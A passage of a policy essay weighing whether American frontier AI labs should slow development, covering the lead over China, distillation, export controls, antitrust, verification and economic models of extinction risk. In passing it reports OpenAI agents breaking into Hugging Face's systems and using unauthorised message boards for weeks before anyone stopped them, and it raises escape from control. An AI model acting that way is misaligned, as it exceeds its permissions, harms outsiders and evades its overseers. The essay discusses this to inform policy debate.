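Now treat the American developers, bound by one law, as a single player facing Chinese developers whom Congress cannot fine. If China carries on regardless, America scores 1 by racing. Slowing scored 0 in the table because the two players started level. A player who starts far enough ahead can slow down and still be in front, which we might score as 2. If *p* is the probability that the lead survives, slowing is better when

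2 × *p* > 1

or when the lead is more likely than not to survive. The scores are made up, but they show why so much of the argument is about how many months ahead the Americans are.

### How long is the lead?

The leading American companies are nearly level. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index of test scores in November only when users set it to maximum effort. One setting lower, the top models tied. A company that waits alone can therefore lose its place quickly. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's view that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June.

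Estimates of how far China trails the United States vary more. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Many other estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones. This is a rough substitute for comparing the countries, since the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows each day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

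Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used METR's time horizons to estimate the gap at 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but Epoch AI also puts the average gap since January at four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking ability alone at six to seven months.

The choice of tests accounts for some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to train for. Converting scores into time also adds uncertainty. Epoch AI's four-month gap equals 8 points on its index, but it puts the frontier's rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. At that rate, 8 points would take nearly seven months. Both figures can be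 right if the frontier has risen faster than usual in 2026.

All these measures use public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. For this reason, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's estimate of seven, for a total of nine. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* also gives nine months, but as a forecast of how far Chinese models might slip. WPXI reports Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead.

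The table shows how much of each lead a 60- or 90-day wait would use up if it delayed American developers once, by its full length, while Chinese developers kept their pace.

| Estimate | Lead in days | Used by 60 days | Used by 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, open-weight, 3 December | 93 | 65% | 97% |
| Epoch AI, open-weight, 2026 average | 122 | 49% | 74% |
| Mozilla, open-weight, September | 134 | 45% | 67% |
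| Epoch AI, Chinese models since 2023 | 213 | 28% | 42% |
| ChinaTalk, including unreleased models | 274 | 22% | 33% |

Amodei's proposed waiting period would cost less than this per model, but it would apply again to every new one. In the earlier example it lengthened a 75-day cycle to between 85 and 120 days, depending on the wait and on how much each model speeds up research. When development falls to a fraction *s* of its old pace and the rival keeps that pace, a lead of *L* days lasts for

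*L* / (1 − *s*)

days. In the milder case *s* is 75/85, and a seven-month lead would last about five years. In the harsher case *s* is 75/120, and it would last about 19 months. A 93-day lead would last 26 months or eight months. Amodei would also let a qualified agency extend the wait considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, so 90 days is not a ceiling.

A slowdown under the proposed rule therefore looks affordable for a year or more on most of these estimates, but not indefinitely.

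### Would Chinese developers keep their pace?

The calculation assumes that rivals would keep going, but ChinaTalk disputes this. Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. They also buy training data and practice tasks for less a few months after American companies paid full price, and they copy techniques that others have shown to work. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream.

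ChinaTalk estimates how much Chinese companies gain by following American ones, using work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation, or copying from released American models, seems to help Chinese companies recover six and a half of those months. If American companies waited six more months to release each model, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to copy, and the gap might barely change.

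The same figures suggest that a limit on compute would reduce the American lead by less than it might seem. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds equally to the lead, each adds a little over three months. American companies could then give up half their computing power and still keep most of the 13-month lead. But the evidence for the distillation estimate is thin and depends heavily on experiments that DeepSeek published in 2025.

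Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the lead in models matters less than the lead in chips, where the United States has about nine times China's total. Suppose China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount. The United States would have 17 times as much compute left for running AI systems (8.5 times China's current total, against 0.5). Even if its models were no better than China's, it could run far more AI workers and cyber defenders. This is a good reply to the fear that losing a few months would be decisive, but it only works while the advantage in chips lasts.

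### Can chip controls and security buy time?

To protect that advantage, Amodei supports limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A longer lead would give Americans more time to work on safety. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, called access to chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would gain from the controls even if nobody slowed down.

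Recent evidence suggests that the export controls are hurting Chinese AI developers. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, so they could use the chips without importing them. After the Nvidia scandal, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals. According to Tom's Hardware, the region now has spare capacity, and Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has reportedly delayed its releases.

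Smuggling is a second leak, and Nvidia's chief executive has acknowledged under oath that some chips reached China. But a developer that relies on smugglers needs a steady supply of new chips to stay near the frontier, and ChinaTalk's 16-to-1 ratio already includes what Chinese companies rent abroad. These leaks have narrowed the American advantage but not removed it.

Copying American models is harder to stop. ChinaTalk describes a campaign attributed to Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges with Claude. American companies now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says its defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. But resellers in China still offer access through foreign accounts. A coding model also has to show customers its edits and commands, and rivals can train on those to improve at coding, the skill that matters most for building the next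 model.

A foreign state could suddenly end the American lead by stealing the companies' models. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND report to argue that the companies are not on course to prevent this, and thinks a slowdown would give them time to fix their security. Anthropic is using its six-week delay partly for that purpose. On this view, a short slowdown could protect more of the lead than it loses.

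Controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's processors, and Zhipu trained its GLM-5 model entirely on them, according to AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*. Qian replies that China mainly lacks enough advanced chips and the memory they need, and that its plentiful electricity cannot make up for this. One good model trained on Huawei chips does not show that China can produce enough of them, but every year of controls gives Huawei more guaranteed customers. The controls may well delay China now but lead to a stronger competitor later.

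American developers might move abroad. Renting a data centre in the Gulf would not be enough to escape American limits, since Congress can regulate what American companies do overseas and the government controls exports of the best chips. A company would have to move its headquarters and researchers, and would still depend on American chip designs. It seems more likely that founders and investors would gradually start new companies elsewhere. No country has yet limited training strictly enough for anyone to measure the effect.

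People in Washington told Qian that they would be comfortable slowing down once the American lead was bigger, but nobody could say how big it had to be. If they always want a bigger lead, export controls will lengthen it, but no one will ever use it to proceed more cautiously.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

The American companies could agree to slow down without waiting for Congress, but their agreement might break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn deals between competitors to limit output, whatever the motive. A promise by five companies to hold back their next models for 90 days would look a lot like such a deal.

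Safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected the public from shoddy engineering. Agreements about research can also be challenged. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled. Executives who agree with competitors to limit output can go to prison, and injured customers can claim three times their losses.

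Antitrust law still allows each company to slow down on its own. Companies can usually agree on how to test models, because courts weigh the benefits of a common standard against its effect on competition. They may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them. The Supreme Court has protected such lobbying since 1961, even when its aim is to weaken competition. Altman was therefore right that OpenAI could write safety cases without an antitrust exemption, and Amodei was right that some kinds of coordination need the government's support.

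Congress could provide that support through an antitrust exemption, or the president could provide it under existing law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the executive branch sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it for medical supplies in 2020. President Trump has shown no wish to use it to slow AI.

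Smaller developers have reason to be suspicious of any antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, objected that the rules should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Gomez competes with those companies, but his worry is fair, because they could agree on delays that suit their own release schedules or on standards that only they can afford to meet.

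### Would China accept limits?

China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and in November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Since 2023 Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public. Officials use the assessment largely to control political content, but it also gives them a power over releases that American officials lack. China's official AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, lists loss of human control among the risks.

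The most recent step, a small one, came in September, when the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes this in a note to his November essay. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it does not limit the AI systems anyone trains.

China would have some reason to go further in restricting AI. A Chinese model that escaped control would probably do damage in China first. A cap on the most capable models would also bind American companies before Chinese ones, which have not reached that level yet.

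Amodei's plan offers China a poor deal, though, because China would have to accept limits while the United States went on denying it chips. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the state-run newspaper Global Times called his proposal an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Trump is no keener on slowing down, and Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says this thinking is common in Washington and criticises it as a zero-sum story in which the first country to build human-level AI takes everything. If both governments believe that story, each will see the other's offer to slow down as a trick.

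Amodei does not expect a general pause. The Los Angeles Times sets out his list of possible agreements, from easiest to hardest:

- a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
- testing of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body;
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement;
- a limit on the overall pace of development, or a full pause.

### Could anyone check?

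Rosenbacke and colleagues point to a precedent from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors into their missile sites. Monitoring AI development by satellite is harder than counting missiles on site, because satellite images can show where a data centre is and help estimate its power supply, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

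Rules on large pretraining runs would be the easiest to enforce, but they are becoming less effective. Qian cites an estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power fell from 67 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent by late 2026. Much of the rest goes to later training, which a company can split into many smaller runs.

Embedded evaluators could see this work, but neither country is likely to give the other's inspectors the same access as employees, because the inspectors might leave with the companies' secrets. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a less intrusive method in 2023, in which chips would store occasional snapshots of a model so that inspectors could later check what a company had trained. It would only work if inspectors knew where all the chips were, including smuggled chips and those Huawei makes.

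Without checks, a country can sign an agreement and then break it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

The easier items on Amodei's list need less trust. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test whether it helps to make a biological weapon, without entering the company that built it. There is no such public evidence of whether a company is obeying a speed limit on its internal research, so today's verification methods are too weak to support one.

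However, inspectors would not have to detect cheating immediately. Suppose both countries agree to halve their pace, but China secretly continues at full speed for four months before anyone notices. It would gain two months, which is less than even the 93-day lead, so the Americans could speed up again while still ahead. This reasoning fails if the secret work triggers recursive self-improvement, because China's pace would then increase during those four months, and nobody knows by how much.

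## Do the benefits of slowing frontier AI outweigh the costs?

American developers could probably slow down for a year or more without losing their lead. But a slowdown would delay any benefits AI brings to medicine, science and incomes, and it would give officials more power over private research. Whether it is worth those drawbacks depends on how much harm the extra time would prevent.

### Harm to outsiders, and cures that come late

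A developer earns the profits from a new model but would bear only part of the damage if the model caused a catastrophe. Most of the victims would be outsiders who never agreed to the risk. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in the test that led OpenAI's agents to break into its systems. In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Companies could eventually rebuild after such an attack, but nobody could undo an engineered pandemic or human extinction.

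Delay can also do irreversible harm, because people may die waiting for cures. Amodei gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, any delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

However, delaying a model by six weeks would not necessarily delay a cure by six weeks. In his June essay, Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, and he fears that AI will overload the system with new candidates. If regulators already have more drugs than they can handle, releasing a model slightly later changes little. Patients would wait the full six weeks longer only where discovery is the bottleneck.

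### Why permanent damage favours going slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) asked when society should adopt a promising technology gradually. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have already switched will be unable to switch back. A school system, for instance, might find it impossible to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

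Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely, so a sector that waits can learn more before it commits.

Suppose a sector produces *O* a year with the old technology and *N* with the new one, and these amounts grow at rates *k* and *g*. People discount the future at rate *ρ*, which is higher than either growth rate. They think a disaster is coming with probability *μ*, and if it is, it arrives at a rate of *λ* a year. The sector gets stuck with probability *η*, and the harm each year is then *h* times *N*. In the simplest version of the model, the sector should switch when

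*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O* / (*ρ* − *k*) + (*h* − 1) × *N* / (*ρ* − *g*)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now, and the right side is the yearly chance of getting stuck in a disaster times the value of everything the sector would then lose. As *μ* falls, switching makes sense for more sectors. A private company counts only the harm it would suffer itself, so it uses a smaller *h* and switches too early.

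In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the affected sectors would be stuck with the new technology, with yearly damage of one to five times their output. If the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year and the new one at 2.6 per cent, the best adoption path takes about 40 years to bring the new technology to every sector. If the new one grows at 3.8 per cent, it takes almost 60 years.

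Faster progress is a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay loses only a small share of the total gains. This result holds only if the potential damages are large (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024, published version).

Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports caution, but it covers the use of a technology, and AI developers can do harm before anyone outside uses their systems. One policy they recommend is keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a time while letting the others choose freely. Congress could do that without slowing AI training. They also assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology. But much of the evidence about rogue AI agents came from running capable systems, so slowing development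 might also slow learning.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises growth to a rate *g*, but each year of use brings a probability *δ* of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

*δ* × *v* < *g*

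where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of American life at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. If AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk, the cost is 6 per cent, and society should carry on. At a 2 per cent risk the cost is 12 per cent, and it should stop immediately.

As people get richer, *v* rises at a speed that depends on their risk aversion. With a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At the 1 per cent annual risk, society should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, so society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 per cent richer and has faced a 4 per cent chance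 of extinction.

In Jones's second model, extinction is a one-time risk taken when AI is adopted. The table gives the highest risk worth taking, first if AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent, and then if it makes consumption infinite immediately. "Longer lives" means that AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
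|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

People with a risk aversion of 2 or 3 would accept little risk of extinction even for infinite wealth, but would accept much more for longer lives. Extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, while a lower death rate directly offsets the risk of extinction.

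These figures compare using AI now with never using it. Jones notes that safety work might lower the risk, in which case waiting could be best. His second model can be extended to a one-year wait. Take a risk aversion of 2, 10 per cent growth and longer lives, and suppose the risk of extinction today is 10 per cent. In the model's units of well-being, a future with safe AI is worth 458 if it starts now and 449 if it starts in a year. The year without AI is worth 6. Adopting now is therefore worth 0.9 × 458, or about 412. If waiting lowers the risk to *r*, it is worth

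6 + (1 − *r*) × 449

which is more than 412 when *r* is below about 9.5 per cent. A year's delay therefore pays if it reduces the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. That is close to the extra half per cent of people who would die that year because the medical gains came late. A six-week delay would have to reduce the risk by only about 0.05 points.

The answer depends heavily on the starting risk. If it were below about 0.6 per cent, even removing it completely would not justify a year's wait. In the model, death rates also halve as soon as people adopt AI. If medical gains came more slowly, waiting would do less harm. Short delays are easy to justify for anyone who puts the risk at several per cent and thinks the time would be well used.

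Other work on this question reaches different conclusions. A 2025 correction to *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, which builds on Jones's model, finds that some pause is best under certain assumptions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that society invests far too little in AI safety, even under conservative assumptions.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would accept more risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He argues that everyone now alive will eventually die, so if superintelligence could greatly extend their lives, they should often accept a high chance of catastrophe. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes his remark that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Under many assumptions, Bostrom's best plan is to reach the capability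 quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, though in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he said he would not argue that this is the correct stance. Future generations would lose everything if humanity died out but little from a few years' delay. Jones found that giving the future more weight can either raise or lower the acceptable risk. With a risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 per cent if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because longer lives mean that more people are alive.

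### Would companies use the time well?

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time could not act independently or deceive people in any serious way. Studying them to learn about dangerous agents would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave, so researchers have something to study. He believes an extra year or two of safety work could "greatly reduce the risk". According to the Indian Express, his priorities for that extra time include better day-to-day operations, more testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

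A company might use a delay to install chips and prepare a larger training run instead of working on safety. Even honest safety work can speed up development, since a model that follows instructions reliably is also a better product. But the delays of 2026 are somewhat encouraging. OpenAI found previously unknown flaws in its research environments while its training was on hold, and Anthropic says it is moving more than 100 people to security. Outsiders would need access to the companies to judge whether such work justified the delay.

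Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield fear that official approval could make dangerous work seem safe. This is a stronger objection to licensing than to a fixed waiting period, which does not require anyone to certify a model. But a waiting period improves safety only if researchers learn something from it.

### Who should decide?

People whose lives a company puts at risk have a reasonable claim to a say in that risk. But shareholders choose a company's board, and most people affected by AI own no shares in any developer. Amodei accepts this argument and says that slower development would give the public time to debate how society should use AI. Elected officials have the authority to make these decisions, but being elected doesn't mean they will make them well.

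Opponents of regulation often cite the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people and that no central planner can collect it. An official who limited the pace of AI development would have to guess which discoveries the limit would delay and which accidents it would prevent. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack such information, which can make rules "both ineffective and burdensome".

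In his book *Permissionless Innovation*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues more broadly that governments should let people experiment by default and deal with most problems if they arise. He thinks regulators should have to make a compelling case for stopping someone, rather than inventors having to prove that their inventions are safe.

The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) supports this view with an earlier false alarm. In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was research director, withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model because people might use it for fake news and spam. "Today, GPT-2 looks primitive," the article says, and it asks whether international limits would protect Americans' "freedom to build".

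The Trump administration has made a similar case. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In May 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said people were exaggerating the dangers beyond the evidence. In August 2026, after leaving that post, he called a proposal for testing before release "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. "China's gonna win if we do this," he said, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

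Thierer's approach works well when a mistake is small enough to learn from, but it gives little guidance on an accident that society might not survive. Hayek's argument also applies to the companies. OpenAI's managers had the best information available, yet its agents used unauthorised message boards for weeks before anyone stopped them. Unlike the GPT-2 warning, which was a prediction, the July break-ins actually happened.

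The danger that officials would abuse their power is harder to dismiss. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* gives three signs of an extraordinary intervention: it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The essay counts the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a worrying example of government control. It also argues that supporters of such measures should say where they would stop, such as whether they would require approval for every new model or restrict where researchers can travel.

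In June, Amodei proposed limiting the power to block models to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. A law with those limits and a right of appeal would be better than the improvised export order of June 2026. If Congress does nothing, the danger of arbitrary power remains, because presidents can stretch old laws, as that order showed. But a new law would still depend on officials the president appoints, and a hostile president could use it to punish a company.

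### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. Opponents of new agencies often prefer liability, which makes companies pay for harm afterwards. Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* offers some support for this alternative, though it does not study capture. In his model, liability works better in many cases than restricting companies in advance. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) favours liability because its cost depends on what a product does, while an audit costs a start-up about as much as it costs a large company. As a warning, the article cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and, according to the article, never approved a new major carrier.

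If an audit costs $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it on the audit, while one with $100 million spends 20 per cent. Lawfare notes that Amodei wants rules to exempt smaller companies that are not at the frontier, as several bills before Congress would. This helps most start-ups, but a successful one would lose the exemption just as it began to compete with the leaders.

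Unlike an audit, a speed limit on only the most advanced models would make the leaders wait while smaller rivals caught up, which could weaken the leaders' position. A limit on every serious competitor might instead preserve the current ranking. Sacks expects the leaders to use a slowdown for their own benefit. Townhall reports that in September he told them to stop claiming they needed antitrust law suspended, which he said would let them "form a cartel".

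Critics also question the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that METR gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. These ties are a good reason for the government to choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry, but they do not prove bias. METR reached a conclusion unfavourable to Anthropic when it judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed Anthropic's own warning threshold.

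Liability avoids some of these problems but is seriously weak against catastrophes. A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does too little to deter it from taking a small risk of an enormous disaster. Courts may be the better choice for ordinary harms, while the argument for restrictions in advance is strongest for harms too large for anyone to compensate.

### Resilience

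In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree with the companies that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. They think people and organisations will limit how fast society changes, and they want to reform institutions and prepare for accidents. RAND (2026) defines this kind of resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. In practice, it could mean hospitals that can work without their computer networks, or laboratories that check DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

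Kapoor and colleagues write that slowing down "can buy valuable time", but they object to people who treat it as the main source of safety or try to preserve existing institutions unchanged. For example, when sceptics say that clinical trials will hold up new drugs, Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators could make the trials faster and more efficient. They are also less worried than Amodei about an imminent explosion in AI research. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected papers written by AI agents, which suggests that the agents could not yet do open-ended research.

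The argument for resilience is most convincing when the threat comes from criminals and hostile states. AI as Normal Technology estimates that restrictions keep dangerous abilities out of general use for a few months at most, because open models soon catch up. Defenders need to be ready by then anyway. Resilience helps less if a developer loses control of a system powerful enough to defeat those defences. Congress would also have to approve funding for it, so defenders may need the few months a slowdown could give them.

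### A ban

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar think a slowdown is too weak and want to outlaw superintelligence. In Common Dreams, Sanders compares the industry to a driver racing towards a cliff, who should brake rather than ease off the accelerator. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely with anything like current methods, and if they are right, delaying it by two years would not stop it from killing everyone.

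In November Amodei called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks developers can make the risk very small through careful training and testing, and he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible.

In these models, a temporary slowdown makes sense if the risk falls as researchers learn more. If the risk stays above an acceptable level, no one should build the system at all. A ban would then be right even for someone who highly values the possible cures, provided governments could enforce it.

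### Facts and values

Many of these disputes are about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is, how much a year of research would reduce the risk, how soon AI would save lives, and whether officials would stay within the limits of a new law. Evaluators inside the companies could record what researchers learn during a delay, and medical trials will show which AI-designed drugs work. The chance of extinction is much harder to estimate, since nobody can observe extinction repeatedly.

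Some disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. In Jones's model, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, because it would also prevent future generations from existing. People also differ in how much danger they would accept for a longer life. Thierer's supporters give great weight to the freedom to build AI, while supporters of regulation give more weight to the consent of those who would bear the risk.
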